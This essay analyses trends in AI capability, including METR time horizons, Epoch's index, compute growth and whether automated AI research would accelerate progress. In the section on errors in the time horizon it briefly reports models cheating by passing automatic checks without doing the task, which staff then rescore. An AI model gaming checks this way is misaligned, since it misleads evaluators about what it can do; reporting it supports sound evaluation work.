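*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), an online comment, gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A curve through these two points has a b of about 0.81, which implies a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. But someone who wants to hand over work without checking it needs a success rate much closer to 99% than to 50%.

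A model's chance of success on a particular task as long as its 50% horizon may also be far from 50%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

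### Epoch's Capabilities Index

A benchmark, or standard test, stops being useful once the best AI systems answer nearly everything correctly. To follow progress for longer, Epoch AI combines nearly 40 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model gives each system a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, and predicts test results from the gap between them. Because different systems were tested on some of the same benchmarks, the model can place older, easier benchmarks and today's harder ones on one scale. Epoch sets that scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

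In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the highest score, 162.5, with a 90% confidence interval from 159 to 166. The best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year. Epoch fits these two trend lines only to models that set a record for their type when they came out, 13 for the faster line and 10 for the slower. Extending the faster line gives about 170 for the start of 2027, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176.

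Epoch's trend is linear and METR's is exponential, but the two are compatible. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, and at 6 points a year, every 10 months. Whether AI is improving linearly or exponentially therefore depends on which measure one plots.

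### Choosing where the trend starts

METR's estimate of the doubling time depends heavily on the period measured. The table combines the original estimate, METR's January 2026 figure for the period since 2024, the November figure that Faisal reports, and two METR fits, reported by Poleg, to data up to April 2026.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
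| All years to April 2026 | 188 days | 3.8-fold |
| 2023 to April 2026 | 129 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024, as of January 2026 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Latest trend, as of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Over two years, a seven-month doubling time gives an 11-fold increase, and an 89-day doubling time gives a 300-fold one.

If the rate of progress has changed, a shorter period is more relevant, but it contains fewer models. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR had only six data points from the faster period when it first suggested in 2025 that progress might have sped up. The data since 2024 cover less than three years, so by Farmer and Lafond's formula, error in the estimated rate would be the main source of error in any forecast further ahead than that.

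Epoch's index also sped up, though the size and date of the change depend on the analysis. In an earlier study that included older models, Epoch AI estimated that in April 2024 progress rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's horizon in October 2024. Jurvetson's warning about dividing curves applies here too, but the break is probably real because it roughly coincides with a known change in how companies train models. The two measures are only partly independent evidence of the break because they cover many of the same models.

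The pace may have risen again since then. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The gap between 14 and 16.4 is smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score, which is about 3 points either way for recent leaders.

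### Errors in the time horizon

METR has warned since May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. Models sometimes find a way to pass the automatic check without doing the task, so METR's staff review suspicious runs and rescore them. Counting such runs as successes rather than failures raises the estimated horizon. Because the set has few long tasks, a small number of runs can determine where the success curve crosses 50%. If the horizon doubles every four months, the gap between 11 and 270 hours represents about a year and a half of progress.

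The human times are uncertain too. METR's original analysis treats the average time for each task as exact and ignores failed attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with these uncertainties included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

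An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. It still changes the forecast date for AI reaching a given horizon, by about five months if the factor is 2.3 and the doubling time is four months. An error that grows with task length would also change the slope. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have used more skilled people for harder tasks, but did not have the data to check.

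The time a task takes people also isn't proportional to its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Even if models improved at a steady rate, the horizon could rise quickly through the easier range and more slowly afterwards.

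*How to game the METR plot* argues more broadly that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task is almost certain to continue the exponential trend. The assumption makes the horizon rise by a certain percentage for each extra success, but it doesn't determine how many successes new models will add each year, so the line would flatten if models stopped solving harder tasks.

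### A scale without a natural unit

A gain of one watt per kilogram was the same amount of improvement in 1900 as in 2000. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no such unit. Test results can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. A small gain on a benchmark could correspond to a large gain in capability, or the reverse. If Lewis is right, neither trend line can show whether AI capability itself is accelerating, because stretching one part of the scale can turn a straight line into a curve.

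The objection matters less for some questions, such as when a model will reach 170 on Epoch's index. Relabelling the scale would change the number but not the model's test results, so the same curve would reach the same threshold on the same date. But a forecaster still has to choose a curve, and people tend to extend whichever version of the data looks straight. A line that is straight on Epoch's scale would bend on a scale that gave hard benchmarks more weight, so someone who started from that scale might forecast a different date.

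### Computing power and efficiency

Companies have improved AI by training it with more computing power and by finding methods that use that power more efficiently. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. That year, researchers from Epoch and MIT estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

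If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, the same amount of computing power achieves 2.8 times as much each year. The interval around that estimate gives a factor between 1.8 and 5.3. If computing power itself grows 4.5-fold a year, effective computing power grows 13-fold a year, with a range of 8-fold to 24-fold. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency accounts for about two-fifths of this growth, though its share could be from less than a third to just over half.

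Growth in computing power and gains in efficiency are hard to separate, because researchers need computing power to test new methods. If companies could no longer buy more chips, efficiency would probably improve more slowly.

How fast computing power grows depends on spending. Suppose that a dollar buys 40% more computing each year. To use 4.5 times as much computing as the year before, a company has to spend 3.2 times as much, unless it trains its models for longer or makes better use of its chips. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to about $340 billion in five years.

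Researchers disagree about whether more spending also explains the latest acceleration. METR studied Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and found that Anthropic's models had been improving nearly twice as fast since October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed most of the change to the use of AI in research. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily resolve the disagreement because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

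### How far AI pays for its own progress

In the money version of the reinvestment model, sales of one generation of AI pay for the next. Suppose that each dollar a company spends brings in $1.50 of revenue the following year, and that the company reinvests all of that revenue. Its spending then grows by 50% a year. To triple its spending each year, the company would also need to raise a dollar from investors for every dollar of revenue.

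Leading AI companies have relied heavily on such outside money. In September 2024 CNBC reported that OpenAI expected revenue of about $3.7 billion that year and a loss of about $5 billion. Customers were paying for only about 43% of its costs, so without investors it would have had to cut its spending by more than half. AI companies' finances have changed quickly since then, but the companies have continued to raise outside capital. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions Anthropic's very successful public share sale that autumn.

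Large technology companies also build data centres with profits from advertising, shopping and software. Like the military money that helped pay for better aircraft engines, these profits come from outside the technology they improve. The reinvestment model therefore describes the early growth of AI poorly, since investors were paying for returns they expected in the future.

Such funding can grow faster than revenue for years, but it depends on investors expecting AI to repay them. If they came to doubt this, spending could fall well before revenue did. If revenue catches up with costs, companies can continue without new investors, though spending could then grow only as fast as sales. Neither trend line shows where the money comes from, since a dollar buys the same number of chips whether it comes from a customer or an investor.

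### Whether the curve will bend

Many people expect shortages of power, chips, data or money to slow AI progress. The philosopher Toby Ord has also argued that some recent gains came from expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets feedback, and that companies can't keep doing this. Reinforcement learning used to be a small part of training. If it uses 1% of a company's training budget, a tenfold increase raises the total budget by 9%. Once it uses half the budget, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

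Epoch AI is more optimistic about the next few years. In a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, it extrapolated growth in computing power, electricity and data to 2030 and judged that companies could probably overcome each bottleneck it examined. METR likewise saw no evidence at Anthropic of a major obstacle in the next 12 months. But according to Infobae, METR's researchers changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times during the study and were not confident in this conclusion.

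A more general argument is that all exponentials eventually become S-curves, or sigmoids. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential must end, but points out that this doesn't tell us when. The UN has repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates would level off, but they have often kept falling. Energy forecasters repeatedly expected solar power's growth to slow, and it didn't. In early 2026 a team at the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's data and predicted that the horizon would level off, but the next model released did not follow their curve.

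Alexander's examples are good evidence that people can predict a slowdown too early. They are weaker evidence of how often exponentials continue, because he chose them to illustrate that mistake. Someone could make a similar list of trends that ended, including airliner speed and processor clock speed.

For cases where nobody understands the cause of a trend, Alexander suggests Lindy's law, which says that a trend will typically last about as long again as it has lasted already. If it has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next t years is

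t / (T + t).

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so T, the trend's age, is about seven years. The trend then has a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within two years and an even chance of lasting at least another seven.

This result depends on the starting date as much as METR's doubling time does. Epoch's faster trend began in September 2024, about 20 months before Alexander wrote. Setting T to 20 months gives about a 55% chance that the trend ends within two years. Lindy's law is a reasonable default for predicting that AI will keep improving exponentially at some rate, but it is a much weaker reason to expect the current doubling time to last.

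The default also assumes we know nothing about the cause. Alexander agrees that a good model of the process is better than the default, and he asks people who predict a slowdown to state their model. METR decided against fitting an S-curve to its own data because the horizon had not begun to level off, so the data could not determine the ceiling, as with Moore's first chips.

### The record of AI forecasts

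OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of 110 minutes. Extrapolating from there to November 2026 gives about 12 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months, the long-run trend, and about 49 hours if it doubles every four months. The reported horizon of GPT-6 Astra is a working week, or about 40 hours, so the long-run trend was too low by a factor of about three and the faster one was close. The comparison is approximate because METR changed its set of tasks during this period. A forecaster in early 2025 would also have had little evidence for choosing the faster rate.

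*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by a group of forecasters, assumed faster-than-exponential growth. One of its trend lines put the 80% horizon at about four hours by the end of 2025. In August, GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. A commenter in tdo's discussion called this strong evidence against the scenario's model and doubted that any system would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year. Another noted that the best score on SWE-bench, a programming test, was about 75%, while the scenario had forecast 85% by the end of the month.

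By early 2026, however, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours, according to Naam. The scenario had been wrong by months, though its critics could easily have concluded from GPT-5 that it was wrong by years. The scenario's error later grew. Naam writes that it projected tasks of several months by late 2026, but two working months are about eight times as long as GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon. Closing that gap would take nearly a year at the current rate of progress.

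Some forecasts of AI's effect on research have been too low. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR estimated that capability progress at Anthropic had sped up by a factor of about 2 (range 1.3 to 3), and it attributed most but not all of that speed-up to AI.

Epoch's index has so far stayed within its prediction interval. No model in Epoch's September data had beaten Claude Fable 5's score from June, so by mid-August the record was two points below the trend line, or less than two months behind it.

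These forecasts are too few for a test like Farmer and Lafond's. They also overlap, because most concern the same models over the same two years. Still, the errors went in both directions. The long-run exponential and the predicted S-curve were too low, and the faster-than-exponential scenario was too high.

### Test tasks and real work

People often use METR's graph to forecast more than test results. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely people share it, often to suggest that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. METR has been more cautious. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) noted that AI systems at the time could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant, and that it was unclear how rising capabilities corresponded to real-world effects.

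METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour time horizon wouldn't let AI automate all jobs. Its human completion times come from people new to the task, and someone who knows the project would often finish faster. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields could differ by several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that a computer can't score automatically. AI agents did much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of checking it automatically.

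AI companies' internal data now allow a rough comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete real research tasks on their own.

| Human work required | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If METR's type of curve fits these figures, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. That is not much slower than METR's trend. But GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon on METR's tasks is about 18 times as long.

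The same curves give an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. Each curve has only two points, and these values are far outside the range of the data, but they suggest that agents learned to complete more long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. METR expects horizons at different success rates to follow similar trends, but they apparently did not on these tasks.

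Naam finds a similar pattern at the 80% standard. He estimates a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after correcting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes for Google. Horizons inferred from Epoch's index and METR's tasks are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam concludes that AI is improving much more slowly in real work than the famous charts imply. OpenAI's figures support this for work that must be reliable, but less so for tasks where a 50% success rate is useful, such as those where a researcher can quickly check the result and try again.

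The comparison could also understate progress, because OpenAI's staff may have given models harder work of the same length as the models improved. Success also depended strongly on the type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

Forecasting human-level AI requires a threshold as well as a trend. Kokotajlo could measure the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, but nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to human-level AI. One candidate is a working year, or about 2,000 hours. The table shows how many months AI would take to reach it, starting either from GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of 40 hours or from the 2.2 hours calculated for OpenAI's real tasks.

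| Doubling time | From 40 hours | From 2.2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 20 months | 35 months |
| 5 months | 28 months | 49 months |
| 7 months | 39 months | 69 months |

The dates range from less than two years away to almost six, even with a fixed threshold and exponential growth. The range is wider if the growth rate itself changes. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi warns that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can dramatically change when things happen.

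A model could also reach 2,000 hours on software tasks with clear answers and still be unable to decide which research is worth doing. METR's November update included some tasks that require this kind of judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One round of results can't show how quickly models are improving at such tasks.

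## Whether AI that does AI research would change the rate

AI models already write code, run experiments and monitor training for the companies that build them. If models could do all of this research, AI would differ from engines and chips, because more efficient AI software would let the same computers run more AI researchers. Until now, research effort has grown only as fast as companies could hire people and buy equipment, so past rates of improvement may not continue.

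In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Yudkowsky later called the returns on cognitive reinvestment the key issue. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out that automation alone would not guarantee an explosion, because the difficulty of finding improvements could grow faster than AI's ability to find them. They ask when AI progress would undergo a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it would speed up even if people supplied no additional labour or computing power.

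### The condition for acceleration

The answer follows from the research-effort equation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers those computers can run, so research effort is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation gives

(1/A) · dA/dt = C · A^(λ − β),

where λ measures how much additional researchers contribute, β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find, and C is a constant. Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, or in other words if the returns parameter r = λ/β is above 1. It slows down if r is below 1.

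Without automation, growth accelerates only if φ · r is above 1, where φ is the exponent that relates research effort to performance. Chips have an r of about 5.2, but their φ was only about 0.19, so φ · r was about 1 and density grew steadily. Full automation makes φ equal to 1, so an r above 1 is then enough for growth to accelerate.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the condition in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine an AI researcher that writes one paper a month and doubles its efficiency after two papers. After two months, the same computer can run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, they last 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the whole infinite series of doublings takes eight months. Improvements become harder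 to find in both cases, but the number of papers needed more than doubles each time only in the first.

When λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table is for a case in which the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 13-fold in a year |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 46-fold in a year |
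| 1 | 1.00 | 4,096-fold in a year |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | infinite after 5.6 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | infinite after 2.7 months |

If researchers duplicate some of each other's work, λ is below 1 and the time per doubling changes more gradually. With an r of 3 and a λ of 0.5, for example, each doubling takes 79% as long as the last instead of 63%. The threshold for acceleration is still an r of 1.

Princeton CITP rules out an infinite growth rate for machine intelligence and treats exponential growth as the obvious alternative. But growth could instead accelerate for many doublings and then slow as the software approached a physical limit.

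Automation would probably also cause a sudden increase in the speed of progress at the start, whatever the value of r. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that the same computers could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Forethought guesses that with that many copies doing research, the doubling time might fall to a month or two. Even if r were 0.7 and progress then slowed, AI might improve in the following year about as much as it now does in a year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

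### Forethought's estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Forethought relies mainly on Epoch AI's analyses of this kind, which measure effort by the number of researchers in a field.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
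| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 |

Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of these. The 5th-to-95th-percentile range for r there is 0.8 to 2.4, so even this estimate leaves some doubt about whether r is above 1. Forethought also estimates an r of about 4 for algorithms in general. It divides a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Most programmers don't invent algorithms, and Forethought puts little trust in this figure.

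Forethought then makes three adjustments. Better ways of fine-tuning and running models multiply the gains from better training methods, which might double r. New capabilities, which measures of efficiency largely miss, might double it again. These two adjustments lead to a best guess of 1 to 4. But all the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some of the progress may have depended on that growth, so Forethought lowers its estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed amount of computing power.

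At the bottom of that range, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, and at the top about 71% as long. The adjustments affect the answer more than the data do. If the only adjustment to the image-recognition figure of 1.4 is to halve it for fixed computing power, r is 0.7 and progress slows. The upward adjustments are plausible in direction, but nobody has measured their size. The image-recognition figure also describes how efficiently a model can be trained, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently a trained model can be used.

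Whatever r is now, it must eventually fall to zero, because there is some best possible software for a given set of computers. Forethought sees no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability. It expects companies to train the first fully automated researchers with far more computation than a human brain performs before adulthood, which suggests that training could become much more efficient. That is a reason to expect many more doublings, but it doesn't show that each would take less time than the last.

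### Whether researchers can replace computing power

AI systems that do research would need computers both to run and to carry out their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If the number of computers were fixed, a much larger workforce would have to share them.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A standard formula for research effort R is

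R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ),

where L is research labour and E is computing power for experiments. (When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L times E.) Suppose that L and E both start at 1, and that only L grows. The table shows the resulting R.

| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

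If σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour could at most double research effort, and the feedback would soon stop. If σ is 2, more labour would keep helping a great deal.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They looked at how companies responded to changes in the relative price of labour and computing power, since a company that switches heavily to whichever becomes cheaper can easily substitute one for the other. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. It is also unclear whether experiments have to become larger as models do. If small experiments remain informative, better software reduces the computing power each one needs, so the same computers can run more of them every year. But if experiments must be close to the size of the largest models to be informative,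 a fixed number of computers can run only a fixed number of them.

Forethought is fairly optimistic on this point. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. Automated researchers with plenty of time could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, and work on methods such as prompting that need little computing power. These are good reasons to expect fewer wasted experiments, but the feedback depends on continuing gains, and removing waste gives only a limited one.

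Other evidence suggests that software progress has depended on growing computing power. Cunningham and colleagues discuss an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that the efficiency of pretraining, the long first stage of training, rose 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. If research effort tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, this implies an r of about 0.83 for the largest models and 0.37 for small ones. With either value, progress would slow down after automation.

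However, researchers may have found methods that work best in large models because they expected to have more computing power every year. If the supply had been fixed, they might have looked for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Past data can't show how well that would have worked, because companies had little reason to try it.

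Training time is a separate obstacle. If every new model takes two months to train, a company can produce only six generations a year, however fast its researchers think. Forethought suggests using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain could cut a run to a third of its length and still allow a tenfold increase in what it achieves. If each run took a third as long as the last, starting from two months, all the later runs together would take one more month. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an acceleration rather than prevent it. This is convincing only while the efficiency gains are large, since a company with a gain of 20% can't both shorten training much and improve the model much.

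### How strong the feedback is now

People still direct most AI research, so φ should be below 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is now. They multiply r by the effect of better software on AI capabilities, then by the effect of those capabilities on research effort. The product has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate by itself.

They measure capabilities with Epoch's index and set r to 1, because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. According to Epoch's data, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, and they assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. With an r of 1, a gain of 4.5 points has to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

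Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by about 48%, roughly half the increase required for the feedback to sustain itself.

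Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The next table shows how large r would have to be for progress to accelerate under each figure.

| Gain in productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | r needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2.1% | 7.3 |
| 2-fold | 4.4% | 3.6 |
| 4-fold | 9.1% | 1.8 |

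The required r is within Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2 only in the last row. But the result is sensitive to how fast software is improving. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples every year, while a 2026 estimate that covers all stages of development puts the gain at tenfold. At the tenfold rate, r would be about 2.1 if research effort still tripled each year, and a productivity gain of 9% a point would be more than enough. However, research effort has probably also grown faster recently because companies now use so much AI in research, which would lower r again.

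An average over 16 points could also hide a recent change. If productivity rose 1.2-fold over the first eight points and 3.4-fold over the last eight, the total would still be about fourfold, but the latest gains would be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. In a METR (2026) note, two of the nine economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

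METR researchers found a reason for caution when they had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress had nearly stopped by the time they had spent a few thousand dollars. People spent about $2,500 on labour for each 1% gain, but their returns diminished much more slowly. This result comes from a single run on one task, so it doesn't show what later models could do, but it illustrates how agents could give research a sharp boost by exhausting the easy improvements.

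A boost of this kind can also end because AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step came to need no computing power, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can check the result, such as in making programs run faster. They therefore think progress in such narrow skills could accelerate well before progress in the broader abilities that matter to most of the economy.

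Feedback through other parts of the economy could work in the opposite direction. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. In a 2026 working paper, Davidson, Basil Halperin and two colleagues developed a general theory of how several kinds of technology improve one another. Cunningham and colleagues use it to show that the strengths of the different loops can be added together. With a fourfold productivity gain, the software loop has a strength of about 0.56, so loops through revenue and data would have to contribute another 0.44 to bring the total to 1. Those loops would act more slowly than the software loop, and nobody has good estimates of their strength.

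### What AI companies report

Most of the direct evidence comes from AI companies. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement (level 0) to full autonomy (level 5). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls leading, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

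According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic made the index by compiling about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and grouping them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The ratings could therefore contain errors that the two models share. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees, which could allow an independent check.

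Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. If those tasks used to take 26% of researchers' time and now took none, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also speeds up work that it doesn't lead, so the true effect could be larger. But a modest gain in reliability could move many tasks from level 3 to level 4 at once, raising the index much more than the pace of research.

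Other measures show smaller gains the closer they are to the final result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Staff estimated that their own productivity rose about fourfold, and METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving faster by a factor of about two. More code is not necessarily better code, and researchers who code faster still have to wait for experiments. There is also some evidence that the models' judgment has improved. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

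OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. Computing power is an input to research. The rate at which OpenAI's agents complete real research tasks is closer to an output, and OpenAI estimates that this rate doubled between March and October for tasks of two to four hours.

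A one-time increase in research productivity would speed up progress only temporarily. If AI doubled research effort once, and effort then grew at its old rate, software would improve faster at first. But further improvements would become harder sooner, and the growth rate would fall back. With an r of 1 and efficiency tripling each year, software would end up about eight months ahead of its old path and then improve at the old rate. The temporary speedup would look much like the start of a lasting acceleration.

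Observers disagreed about whether Claude Mythos Preview marked the beginning of a faster trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that it might. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. He warned that a single strong result might come from an unusually large increase in training computing power that the company couldn't repeat.

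Epoch's index for September supports Todd more than his opponents, since the record score was slightly below the existing trend line. METR's finding about Anthropic favors his opponents, though a lasting doubling of the rate would not by itself make it keep rising. Naam's estimates for real work are another reason for doubt, because if reliable performance on real tasks lags far behind test scores, researchers gain less from each new model than the scores imply, and the feedback is weaker.

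### Telling an acceleration from a temporary jump

Forecasts that AI research will be automated are easy to confuse with forecasts that progress will accelerate. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. In a 2025 survey that METR published, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that the growth of effective computing power would speed up threefold by 2029. Clark's forecast and the survey's could both be reasonable, because full automation would not lead to a lasting acceleration if r were below 1.

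If progress accelerates, efficiency should double in less and less time. Starting from Forethought's doubling time of six months, and leaving out the initial jump in speed, an r of 1.4 under full automation would make the next three doublings last about 4.9, 4.0 and 3.3 months. With an r of 0.7, they would last about 8, 11 and 15 months. Because the current doubling time is uncertain by a factor of nearly three, several doublings could pass before outsiders knew which path AI was on. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, likewise warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

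Growth in computing power makes the test harder because it can raise capabilities even if software progress is slowing. Sceptics would expect software to improve more slowly whenever companies stopped adding computers, and agents to keep running out of easy improvements. A political slowdown could also produce similar figures. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive has called for companies to coordinate a slower pace.

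Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how much computing power they use for each new model, how fast their software efficiency grows, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI. The most informative test would be to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, but that would be expensive. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, a shortage of computing power would soon limit what millions of AI researchers could contribute.
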